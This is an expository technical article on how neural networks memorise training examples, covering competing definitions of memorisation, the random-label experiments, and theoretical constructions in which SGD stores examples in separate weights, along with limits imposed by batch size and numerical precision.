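# Memorising a training set in a network's weights, and whether this can be separated from learning the target function

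## What it means for a trained network to memorise an example

Memorisation is the retention of particular training examples in a trained model, as distinct from a general rule that the examples share. An image classifier trained on labelled photographs may learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and may also retain the fact that one blurred photograph is labelled "frog". Language models do both too. They add numbers that never appeared together in their training text, and some reproduce long passages of novels word for word. Memorisation matters for accuracy, privacy (a model may retain someone's phone number) and copyright. It also matters for theory, because statisticians long took a perfect fit to the training data as a sign that a model had not learned the general rule.

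### Weights, loss and error

A neural network is a function $f_w(x)$ that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. The subscript $w$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $\ell(f_w(x), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the label $y$. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), draws a small batch $B$ of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch:

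$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \nabla_w \, \ell(f_{w_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $|B|$ is the batch size, and the gradient $\nabla_w \ell$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training repeats the step many thousands of times and usually passes over the whole training set more than once.

The simplest case shows why gradient descent naturally tends to memorise. If the network is a weighted sum of its inputs and the batch holds one example, the update becomes $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, e_t \, x_i$, where $e_t$ measures the prediction error. The step adds a scaled copy of the input to the weights. Later steps may reinforce, obscure or cancel that copy.

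The aim of training is to approximate the target function, the rule that assigns correct labels to inputs, including inputs outside the training set. Training error is the share of training examples that a classifier $h$ gets wrong. What one actually cares about is the chance of a mistake on a fresh example, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define as

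$$L_D(h) = \Pr_{(X,Y) \sim D}[h(X) \neq Y]$$

for examples drawn from a distribution $D$. They call it the true risk. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples held back from training. The difference between true risk and training error is the generalisation gap.

Real training sets contain label noise, meaning that some labels differ from the target function's output. If one photograph in twenty is mislabelled at random, even the target function will fail to match, on average, 5 percent of the labels in new data with the same noise. No classifier can have a lower expected error, and statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error.

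### The random-label experiment

Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training set. Classical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap only when the functions available to the learner have limited capacity, which is roughly their ability to fit arbitrary labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a crude test of this capacity in working networks. The researchers took CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained standard image networks on the result without changing the SGD settings. Random labels have no connection to their pictures, so a network can get them right only by retaining each one individually.

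| Network | Weights | Training / test accuracy, true labels | Training / test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

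These runs used no explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which discourages fitting noise by pulling weights towards zero. Test accuracy on random labels was necessarily 10 percent, the same as guessing. Training on random labels took longer than on true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, and still reached 91.18 percent with weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing units during training). Weight decay did stop one network, AlexNet, from converging on random labels.

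Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on intermediate cases, in which each label had some probability of being corrupted. The networks fitted every one of these training sets perfectly, while test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the corruption increased. At moderate levels of corruption, a single set of weights held both a usable rule and many exceptions to it, which makes it reasonable to ask whether the two can be separated.

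Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment with random labels shows SGD is not confined to a small and simple part of what such a network could express, so the old guarantees cannot be defended on that basis. If the reachable functions were that limited, training error on random labels would have been high, but it was low. The low test error on true labels therefore cannot come from an inability to memorise.

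The experiment shows only that the network trained on true labels could have memorised much of its training set, not that it did. The network trained on random labels may also have done more than store examples, since such networks can learn some of the structure in the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports a later experiment in which networks were trained on randomly labelled CIFAR10 images and then on fresh images. The first round of training helped the second under some settings and hurt it under others, where the later layers had become too specialised.

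### Five definitions

Researchers use "memorise" in several senses. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six, and work on privacy and copyright adds more. Readers need only five of these to follow the arguments.

The loosest definition of memorisation is interpolation, which means that a model fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. This is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish memorising from learning, since a network that had learned a noiseless target function exactly would also satisfy it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, raise the same objection to a definition for language models that counts a passage as memorised when the model correctly predicts its next token (a word or piece of a word), pointing out that this only measures accuracy.

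In a stricter sense, a network memorises when its training error falls below the best achievable error on new data. If 5 percent of labels are wrong at random and a network errs on only 1 percent of its training set, it must have fitted at least four in five of the wrong labels, which no general rule would have produced. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, apply the idea to linear regression, where labels are real numbers with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and memorising means pushing the squared training error well below $\sigma^2$. The definition doesn't apply to noiseless data, where the best achievable error is already zero.

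Both of these describe a model and its whole training set. To say something about a single example, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compared training with the example and training without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \; - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Feldman defines the memorisation score of a training example as the probability that the network predicts its label correctly when trained on the full training set, minus the same probability when that example is removed from the set. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5. Above that threshold, the network probably gets the example right, and would probably have got it wrong without training on it.

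Computing the score exactly would take a new round of training for every example. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) introduced an estimate that needs less computation. It trains many networks on random subsets of the training set and compares those that saw the example with those that did not. Lukasik and colleagues used 400 subsets, each with 70 percent of the training set. For text, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes the same comparison but measures how well the model predicts the passage instead of whether it gets a label right.

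A fourth definition counts information. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, picture an observer who knows the full distribution $P$ of examples but has not seen the sample $X$ that went into training. Memorisation is the amount by which the model $M$ reduces that observer's uncertainty about the sample:

$$I(X;M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P)$$

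where $H$ is entropy, measured in bits. Knowledge of the rule contributes nothing, because the observer has it already. Whatever remains is particular to the sample, and it may include details of the inputs that have no bearing on the labels.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, propose a way to measure how much of a single text a model has memorised. They take the number of bits needed to encode the text with a reference model that stands in for the true distribution, and subtract the number needed when the trained model is also available. Their example is a training text that asks for the value of $2^{100}$ and gives all 31 digits. A model that can do the arithmetic can produce the digits without having stored them, so the difference should be small.

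Memorisation means something different when it is measured without a reference model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines total memorisation of labels as the number of bits saved relative to a uniform guess, $\sum_i (\log_2 V + \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i))$ for $V$ possible labels. By that measure, a network that recalls all 50,000 CIFAR10 labels with full confidence holds about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, whether the labels are random or true. All of this information is specific to the sample if the labels are random, whereas most of it comes from the rule if they are true.

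The last definition, that the model holds a copy somebody can get out, is closest to ordinary speech. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. On their account, whether a model has memorised something is a fact about its weights, fixed when training ends. Extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to output the copy, is evidence that the model had already memorised the piece.

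*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes what a memorised passage looks like in a language model, which assigns probabilities to possible next tokens rather than storing text files. The probabilities peak so sharply that one continuation dominates. Given the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and set always to take the most likely token, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B continues with verbatim text from the first Harry Potter book. Courts have not settled whether memorising text this way makes the model itself a copy. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, but an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion.

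A model's ability to output a training example does not prove that it has memorised it. Morris and colleagues argue that users can coerce language models into emitting almost any string, and a model that writes "cat" a thousand times on request has not recalled anything. They also trained models on carefully deduplicated text, then tried to extract passages from both the training set and an unseen test set. For large enough training sets, the two success rates were nearly equal, so the successful extractions can be attributed to the models' general ability to predict text.

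### Hard cases

A lookup table stores each training input with its label, returns the label when exactly that input comes up, and guesses otherwise. It satisfies every definition, although error below the best achievable requires some noise in the labels. With ten classes, the table labels an example correctly with probability 1 if the example is stored and 0.1 if it isn't, so each example scores $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The definitions disagree if the table stores a short numerical fingerprint of each photograph instead of its pixels. The table still interpolates and the scores stay at 0.9, but nobody can recover a photograph from it.

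A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier also stores the whole training set. Given a new input, it returns the label of the closest stored input. It interpolates (as long as no two identical inputs have different labels), it contains all the information in the data, and anyone can read the copies directly. Yet it generalises. Cheng and colleagues cite the classical result that its error is at most twice the Bayes error. Its memorisation scores also differ greatly from the lookup table's. If we remove a typical photograph of a cat, the nearest remaining photograph is probably of another cat, so the prediction doesn't change and the score is zero. If the classes are well separated, most training images therefore have a score of zero, even though the classifier stores all of them.

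*SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) goes too far in taking methods of this kind as a sign that the distinction between memorising and generalising may be moot. The distinction does disappear if we ask whether the model as a whole stores data, but we can still draw it for individual predictions by checking which of them depend on a single stored example.

Suppose a training set contains many correctly labelled photographs of cats and one that is labelled "dog". A network that fits the mislabelled photograph has a score near 1 for it, because the same network trained without it would predict "cat". Storing the label can take very little information. If the remaining data would have given "dog" a probability of one in a thousand, the label takes about ten bits. The weights don't need to store the whole picture, only enough of it to distinguish this cat from the others.

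The opposite case is a typical photograph that the network would have labelled correctly without training on it. The network fits this photograph just as exactly, so interpolation does not distinguish the two cases, but the photograph's score is near zero and its label adds almost no bits to what the rule supplies. The weights may still carry traces of its pixels, which the score cannot detect because it depends only on the label.

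The score does worst on text repeated a thousand times. Removing one copy leaves 999, so the model recites the passage as fluently as before and the score is close to zero. Yet Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that verbatim recall rises steadily with the number of duplicates, as it does with model size and prompt length. Removing all the copies at once fixes the score. The information count depends on why the text is so common. A standard software licence is common in the world, so an observer who knows $P$ can already predict it and it adds little to the count. A page that a faulty web crawler saved a thousand times counts in full, because it is common only in the sample.

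*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses "recitation" for the memorisation of very frequent training sequences and "recollection" for that of rare ones. Recollection may be less common than it seems. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, controlled experiments found that verbatim recall needs a fair amount of repetition, and that apparent recall after a single exposure is often a reconstruction of templated text.

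| | Interpolation | Training error below best achievable | Memorisation score | Information about the sample | Recoverable copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | yes | yes, if labels are noisy | high for every example | all of it | yes |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | yes | yes, if labels are noisy | high only where the nearest other example has a different label | all of it | yes |
| Mislabelled photograph, fitted | fitted | lowers training error below what a rule allows | near 1 | a few bits for the label | not needed |
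| Typical photograph | fitted | no effect | near 0 | almost none for the label | not needed |
| Text repeated 1,000 times | predicted correctly | only if the repetition is an accident of the sample | near 0 with one copy removed | depends on why it is common | yes |

The label-based definitions connect memorisation to training error. Feldman shows that the average memorisation score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap. If the best achievable error is $q$, a network with training error $\hat{e}$ has a gap of at least $q - \hat{e}$, and its average score must be at least that large. Fitting below the best achievable error therefore guarantees that some training examples have high scores. Interpolation guarantees this only if the labels are noisy.

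The same equality gives average scores for the random-label experiment. The small Inception network fitted both versions of CIFAR-10 perfectly, but its average score was roughly 0.14 on the true labels and 0.90 on the random ones. Interpolation is therefore a poor guide to what a network has retained. Varying the network's size shows this even more clearly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, Lukasik and colleagues found that the average score rose with depth up to a 20-layer network and then fell slightly. It fell because training accuracy had reached its ceiling while accuracy on left-out examples kept improving.

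For labels, then, the memorisation score is the most useful of the five, since it distinguishes the mislabelled cat from the typical one. But it describes a training procedure rather than any one trained network, so nobody can compute it by inspecting a given set of weights. The recoverable copy and Morris and colleagues' information count both apply to a single finished model, which matters to anyone who wants to find or delete what the model holds. Neither implies the other in practice. Brown and colleagues note that their results do not settle whether an attacker could recover the data efficiently, even where the model must contain it.

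### What "separated" can mean

Separating memorisation from learning the target function can mean three things. An engineer can reserve certain weights, for instance in a memory layer, and arrange training so that they store example-specific content while the rest of the network learns the target function. The network may also learn the rule before it retains the exceptions, or the other way round, so that stopping training at the right step yields one without much of the other. Finally, someone can take an ordinarily trained network, find the weights or combinations of weights that hold particular examples, and delete them without losing accuracy on new inputs.

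The remaining sense is whether memorising and learning the rule are each possible without the other. A lookup table shows that it is easy to memorise examples without learning the rule. Learning without memorising is harder, and Feldman proved that for data with many rare kinds of example, the best accuracy requires high memorisation scores.

Memorisation may be separable from learning the target function in one sense but not in another. A task may require a network to retain examples but still allow it to store them in separate weights. A network may also learn the rule early in training and later store the exceptions in the same weights, so that the two are separate in time but not in location. The precise question is therefore whether, for a given definition of memorising, kind of data and training method, a network can reach the same accuracy on new inputs as it otherwise would when the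 memorised content is absent, is learned at a different time, or occupies weights that can be identified and removed.

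## Storing the training set in one layer by gradient steps

The most complete separation of memorising from learning is in a theoretical network described by Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022) in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*. In this network, gradient descent only copies the training set into a single layer of weights, one example per row. The remaining layers run a learning algorithm on that copy whenever a new input arrives. Goel and colleagues designed it to show that a network can match any learning algorithm that a short, fast program can express. The design is also relevant to separation because the function of every weight is known, and so is the location of the memorised examples.

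### Parity functions

Ordinary networks do badly on the problem that Goel and colleagues use as their main illustration. An input is a string of $d$ bits, each either $+1$ or $-1$. Someone picks a subset $S$ of the positions, and the label is the product of the bits in those positions:

$$y = \prod_{j \in S} x_j$$

The label is $-1$ when an odd number of the chosen bits are $-1$, and $+1$ otherwise. Such a function is called a parity function. The learner sees labelled examples and must work out $S$, which could be any of $2^d$ subsets.

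If the inputs are uniformly random, someone who knows only part of the rule, even all but one of the bits in $S$, can predict the label no better than chance. The labels of similar inputs don't help either, because changing a single bit in $S$ flips the label.

Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook procedure for solving simultaneous equations) easily recovers $S$ from slightly more than $d$ random examples. A network that memorises every training label without solving these equations will score about 50 percent on new inputs, no better than guessing, so parity functions give about the largest possible gap between memorising and learning.

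### One example per row

The memory layer is a table of weights $W$ with one row for each of the $m$ training examples, one spare row, and $d+1$ columns. Every weight starts at zero. The network appends a constant 1 to the input, giving $z = [x, 1]$, and multiplies each column of $W$ by the matching entry of $z$. A small network then computes a new value for each cell of the resulting grid from the 3×3 patch around it. This small network runs many times with the same weights, which is what "recurrent convolutional" means in the paper's title. A final stage converts each cell to a number and adds these up to give the output $f$.

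SGD passes through the training set once, one example at a time, and changes only $W$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y-f)^2$. Goel and colleagues choose the later layers so that the output at this stage is 0 whatever the input, which makes the derivative of the loss with respect to the output simply $-y$. The final stage has a slope of 18. At step $i$ the layers before it pass back a gradient of 1 to the cells in row $i$ and 0 to every other cell. The chain rule then gives, for column $k$ of row $i$,

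$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ik}} = -18\, y^{(i)} z^{(i)}_k$$

and a step of size $1/54$ moves the weight from zero to

$$W_{ik} = \frac{18}{54}\, y^{(i)} z^{(i)}_k = \frac{1}{3}\, y^{(i)} z^{(i)}_k$$

Row $i$ now holds one third of $y^{(i)}[x^{(i)}, 1]$, and no later step changes it. Each step adds a scaled copy of the input to the weights, as in a plain weighted sum, but puts it in an empty row instead of adding it to the earlier copies.

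The later layers direct the gradient to the next row to write, which is the first unfilled one. The entries of $z$ are all $+1$ or $-1$, so filled rows of the grid contain $\pm 1/3$ and unfilled rows contain zeros. A 3×3 patch is enough to detect a cell in the first unfilled row, because the centre cell is 0 and the cell above it is either filled or part of the border. For such a cell, the small network outputs a marker value of $-1/9$ and has a slope of 1. Over the following layers the marker spreads up and down by one row per layer, replacing the values in the other rows with the constant $-1/9$. A constant has zero slope, so no gradient reaches the weights of those rows. Eventually every cell holds $-1/9$, which the final stage maps to 0. The fractions come from a base-3 code in which the thirds digit holds data, the ninths digit holds the phase (storing or computing), and smaller digits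 hold the state of the program that runs later.

After the $m$ real examples, SGD takes one more step on a dummy example whose bits and label are all 1. This fills the spare row with $1/3$, and since no row of zeros is left, the network switches from storing to computing. When a new input arrives, the layer multiplies every column by that input, so the stored examples reach the next layer mixed with it. The program can also use the spare row to undo this mixing, because the row's entries are all $1/3$, so it comes out as one third of the new input.

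Until the dummy step, the network outputs 0 for every input, including the examples it has already stored, so the loss on each example stays at exactly $\frac{1}{2}$. Just before that step, the weights contain a perfect copy of the training set, but the network classifies none of it correctly, so it has memorised the whole set by the recoverable-copy definition and none of it by the interpolation definition. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this use of gradients is far from the usual picture of SGD making steady local progress on an objective.

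### A worked example

Take $d = 3$ and the hidden rule $y = x_1 x_3$. Three training examples and the dummy produce these rows:

| Step | Input | Label | Stored row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, −1) | −1 | (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/3) |
| 2 | (−1, −1, −1) | 1 | (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3, 1/3) |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | (1/3, −1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| 4 (dummy) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

Multiplying a row's last entry by 3 gives the label, and multiplying the other entries by 3 times the label gives the input. In row 1, the last entry gives $y = -1$, and $-3 \times (-1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (1, -1, -1)$, which is the original input.

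To find the rule, write 1 for every $-1$ and 0 for every $+1$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if position $j$ belongs to $S$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then says that the $s_j$ at its $-1$ positions add up to its label, modulo 2:

$$s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0, \qquad s_2 = 0$$

Substituting $s_2 = 0$ into the first equation gives $s_3 = 1$, and the second then gives $s_1 = 1$. So $S = \{1, 3\}$, and the rule is $y = x_1 x_3$.

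Now suppose the new input $(-1, 1, 1)$ arrives, which was not in the training set. The grid becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & -1/3 \\ 1/3 & -1/3 & -1/3 & 1/3 \\ -1/3 & -1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ -1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the last row by 3 gives the new input followed by a 1. A program that undoes the mixing, solves the equations and applies the rule will output the correct answer, $-1$.

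The memorisation score misses much of what this network stores, as it does with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Without the third example, the two remaining equations allow both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, which give that example different labels. If the program breaks ties at random, the example's score is $\frac{1}{2}$. With a larger training set, the remaining examples would normally determine $S$, and the score would fall to zero.

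The memory layer records a wrong label as accurately as a correct one, so storing the training set depends little on learning the target function. Whether label noise does any damage depends on the program that learns from the stored labels. If the third label were $-1$, elimination would return $\{1,2\}$, a rule that fits all three stored labels but is wrong on half of all inputs. Another program might look for the rule that agrees with most of a larger training set, and so overrule a few wrong labels that remain in the weights.

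### Where the learning takes place

The later layers act as a Turing machine. Its head has a limited number of internal states and moves from cell to cell, reading and rewriting symbols. Each layer carries out one step. A 3×3 patch suffices because a step changes only the cell under the head and moves the head by at most one cell. The number of layers grows in proportion to $t + m + d$, where $t$ is the number of steps the learning program needs.

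Goel and colleagues prove that for any learning program that a machine with $s$ states can run in $t$ steps, some setting of the shared weights makes the trained network output the program's prediction for every training set and every new input. The network can therefore behave differently with the same rows stored in an identical memory layer, depending on the program. With elimination, it predicts parities perfectly once it has enough examples, while with a lookup table it stays at chance on new inputs.

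The shared weights determine the program. They are drawn at random, and gradient descent doesn't change them because their learning rate is zero. After each draw, SGD fills the memory layer, and the resulting network is tested on held-back examples. The search repeats this with new draws and keeps the most accurate network. This is feasible in theory because the number of shared weights depends only on $s$. A draw succeeds with probability at least $s^{-cs^2}$ for some constant $c$, regardless of the number of examples or the length of the inputs.

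That probability is constant but extremely small. The proof uses about $10^4 s^2$ shared weights, or a million for a ten-state machine. If each can take ten values, the chance of drawing one particular setting is 1 in $10^{1,000,000}$. Goel and colleagues say that their constants are far too large to be meaningful in practice. They also concede that a successful draw may produce a program that works only on the problem at hand, and suggest testing draws on several problems to find one that works for parities in general.

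The network has learned the target function by the usual definition, which requires only that its outputs match the function on every input. But no weight contains the rule $y = x_1 x_3$. The network works out the rule from the stored examples at each prediction and doesn't keep it afterwards. The design therefore separates the weights that hold examples from weights that hold a method for finding rules. This is arguably easier than separating them from weights that hold the rule itself, since gradient descent never has to both store the examples and find the rule.

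The division does make it simple to delete a training example. Overwriting one row with a copy of another makes the network behave exactly as if it had trained on the second example twice and never seen the first. Its predictions change only to the extent that the learning program depended on the deleted example.

### The earlier universality theorem

The idea of using SGD as a recording device comes from Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They proved that a network trained by SGD can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided that someone may choose the starting weights. Suppose an algorithm learns some family of functions with accuracy $\alpha$, using a number of examples and a running time that grow at most polynomially with the input length. Then there is a network of polynomial size that SGD, taking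 one example per step, trains to an accuracy that approaches $\alpha$ as the inputs get longer. The starting weights depend on the family but not on which function in it supplies the labels. The result still holds when a small amount of random noise is added to every weight update.

In the proof, Abbe and Sandon build the learning algorithm into the network as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. SGD would ordinarily change the circuit's weights and break it. They prevent this with an activation function (the function each unit applies to its total input) that is flat for all inputs beyond $\pm 3/2$. Every unit in the circuit operates in a flat region, where the derivative is zero, so the gradient for its weights is also zero and SGD leaves them unchanged.

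The memory needs weights that SGD changes only when the circuit triggers a change. Each bit is stored as the sign of one weight. Two paths lead from that weight to the output, and each has a control unit that the circuit operates. When the control unit outputs 2, it cancels the signal on its path, so the gradient there is zero and the weights stay the same. When it outputs 0, it lets the signal through. Abbe and Sandon set the step size so that, if the network's prediction is then wrong, the gradient step multiplies every weight on the path by exactly $-1$, which flips the sign of the stored weight and changes the bit.

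In this scheme, a correct prediction puts the loss at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the network can record an example only by getting it wrong. An algorithm that learned only from its mistakes might see a distorted sample of the data. Abbe and Sandon avoid this by adding random bits to the input. For each training example, the circuit takes a random bit as its guess of the label, prepares to store the input with that guess, and outputs the opposite label. If the guess is right, the output is wrong and the gradient step writes the correct example into memory. Otherwise, the output is right and the weights don't change. Each example has an even chance of being recorded regardless of its content, so the recorded examples are a fair sample, and training takes about twice as many examples as the original algorithm would need.

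For parities on $n$ bits, the network needs $n(n+1)$ bits of memory for examples and about $\log_2(n+1)$ more for a counter. It ignores any input that is a combination of inputs already in memory, since it can already predict that input's label. In the worked example, the new input $(-1,1,1)$ is the bit-by-bit product of the first two stored inputs, so its label must be the product of their labels, $-1 \times 1 = -1$. After roughly $2n$ training examples, the memory holds enough inputs to produce any other input by such products. The network stores only the examples its algorithm needs, whereas the memory layer of Goel and colleagues stores all of them.

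It is no more practical, though, because the proof requires at least $10^{79}$ copies of the memory circuit, a number Abbe and Sandon describe as impractically large. They attribute most of this to an activation function that cubes small inputs, and note that an exponent of 11/9 instead of 3 would reduce the minimum to around a thousand.

Goel and colleagues' main objection to the earlier theorem is that someone must supply the learning algorithm. A circuit for elimination grows with the amount of data, so a random draw of its weights would essentially never succeed. Abbe and Sandon partly answer this by building in a circuit that tries every sufficiently short program on the data and keeps the most accurate. One network can then handle every problem within a given budget of time and examples, but someone still has to write this search, which is itself a learning algorithm, into the weights.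 Goel and colleagues reuse a small set of weights everywhere, which makes the program short enough for random draws to find.

### What averaging does to the record

Both constructions depend on SGD taking one example at a time. If the three worked examples instead arrived as a single batch and their average gradient went into one row of the memory layer, that row would hold $(-1/9, -1/9, 1/9, 1/9)$. The inputs $(-1,1,1)$, $(1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1)$ with labels $1$, $-1$ and $1$ would produce the same row, but those labels follow a different rule, $y = x_2 x_3$, so the averaged row is not enough to determine the rule. If the batch contained all eight possible inputs, every entry would be zero for any rule that involves at least two bits.

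A cleverer network might compute some other average that reveals more. Abbe and Sandon show that no network can get far in this way, using a quantity they call cross-predictability. Draw two rules $F$ and $F'$ at random from the family, measure how well they correlate over random inputs, square the result, and average over many such pairs:

$$\mathrm{CP}_\infty = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_X\, F(X)F'(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

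Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. Cross-predictability therefore equals the chance of drawing the same function twice, which is $2^{-d}$ for $d$ input bits. This is $1/8$ for three bits and less than $10^{-30}$ for a hundred.

The theorem concerns gradient descent with batches of $b$ fresh examples and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every weight at every step. The probability that the trained network labels a new input correctly is at most

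$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{JF}}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{b} + \mathrm{CP}_\infty\right)^{1/4}$$

Here JF, or "junk flow", is the sum over all training steps of the step size times the length of the average gradient when the labels are random. The proof compares a network trained on the true labels with one trained on random labels. If no function the network can compute correlates noticeably with a typical rule in the family, the average gradients in the two cases are almost identical, and the noise hides the remaining difference. The two networks therefore end up with nearly the same distribution of weights. The network trained on random labels is right half the time, so the one trained on the true labels is also right about half the time.

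For 200-bit parities, if $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$ is a million and each gradient averages over the whole distribution of inputs, accuracy exceeds one half by less than one part in a billion. With batches of one example, the bracket is at least 1, so the bound doesn't limit accuracy. This has to be the case, because single-example SGD can learn parities.

In a version of the theorem for parities alone, gradient descent on the full distribution fails for long enough inputs even if the noise variance is only $2^{-d/10}$ and training runs for almost $2^{d/10}$ steps. Abbe and Sandon point out that noise this small in the labels would be harmless, because rounding would remove it and elimination would still work. For a random product of $k$ bits, noisy gradient descent on the full distribution succeeds efficiently only if $k$ stays fixed as the inputs get longer, so the failure does not require a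 parity of very many bits.

The theorem shows that averages over the whole distribution hide individual examples, but it leaves open what happens at batch sizes used in practice, such as 256. With the same value of $\mathrm{JF}/\sigma$, the general bound starts to exclude perfect accuracy only at batches of about $10^{25}$ examples. The proof for parities replaces the exponent $1/4$ with $1/2$, which would still put the threshold at around $4 \times 10^{12}$.

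### Batch size and numerical precision

An average over a few examples can preserve information about them. If the average of three numbers, each 0 or 1, is 0.333, then exactly one of them is 1. Whether a batch gradient preserves single examples therefore depends on how precisely the computer records it. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) works out this dependence for gradients whose entries lie between $-1$ and $1$ and are rounded to multiples of $\rho$.

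| Batch size $b$ | What SGD can achieve | If $\rho = 1/256$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below $1/(8\rho)$ | Whatever any algorithm can learn from individual examples, including parities | Below 32 |
| In between | Unknown | From 32 up to the next threshold |
| Above the order of $\log(d)/\rho^2$ | Only what approximate averages over the distribution allow, which excludes parities | Above a multiple of $65{,}536 \times \log d$ |

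The methods in the last row are statistical-query learners. They can obtain the average of any quantity over the distribution, up to some error, but have no access to individual examples. Large batches and coarse rounding reduce SGD to a learner of this kind because the sampling noise in each batch's gradient becomes smaller than the rounding error.

The positive result in the first row uses a procedure that extracts one complete example from a series of averages. The network stores a guess at the first few bits of an example, which starts empty. Each step gives the fraction of the batch that begins with those bits and, for each later position, the fraction that also has a 1 there. The precision is high enough for rounding to turn these fractions into exact counts. If exactly one example matches, the counts for the later positions are its remaining bits, and the procedure stops. If several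 match, the network extends the guess by one bit, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and repeats with a new batch. If none match, it tries another batch.

The worked examples, written as label followed by input with 1 for $-1$ and 0 for $+1$, are 1011, 0111 and 0010. One of the three begins with 1, so the network picks 1 as its first bit with probability $1/3$. If it does, and the next batch contains the same three examples, only 1011 matches. The fractions of the batch that match and have a 1 in the second, third and fourth positions are then $0$, $1/3$ and $1/3$. The remaining bits must therefore be 011, and the network has recovered the first example. The average number of batches needed grows only linearly with the length of the input. Abbe and colleagues remark that the procedure may also interest privacy researchers, since such extraction is undesirable in their field.

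This requires only modest precision, since halving $\rho$ takes one extra bit. Even if every step uses the entire training set of $m$ examples, gradient descent can match any algorithm that learns from those examples so long as $\rho < 1/(8m)$. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR10, that means 19 bits.

This is compatible with the finding that gradient descent on full averages can't learn parities, because the two results concern different averages. Abbe and Sandon's theorem for parities takes the average over every possible input, so any one example has a negligible share. In a training set of 50,000, each example has a share of $1/50{,}000$, which is detectable with sufficiently precise arithmetic. Averaging erases the record only when combined with noise or rounding that is large compared with one example's share.

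There are gaps besides the unknown range in the table. Abbe and colleagues expect similar results when SGD draws its batches repeatedly from a fixed training set, which they call perhaps the most realistic case, but they don't work out the details. Goel and colleagues leave the question of extending their own memory layer to batches for later work.

### How much carries over to ordinary networks

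Abbe and colleagues warn against using their theorems to explain why deep learning works, because the constructions need a carefully built network with very particular starting weights, which is very different from current practice. According to Abbe and Sandon, the universality theorem is valuable because it shows that nobody can prove limits on deep learning without adding further constraints. Similarly, anyone who believes that gradient descent inevitably mixes stored examples with the rule has to identify what about ordinary networks, starting weights or data forces this, because gradient descent in general does not.

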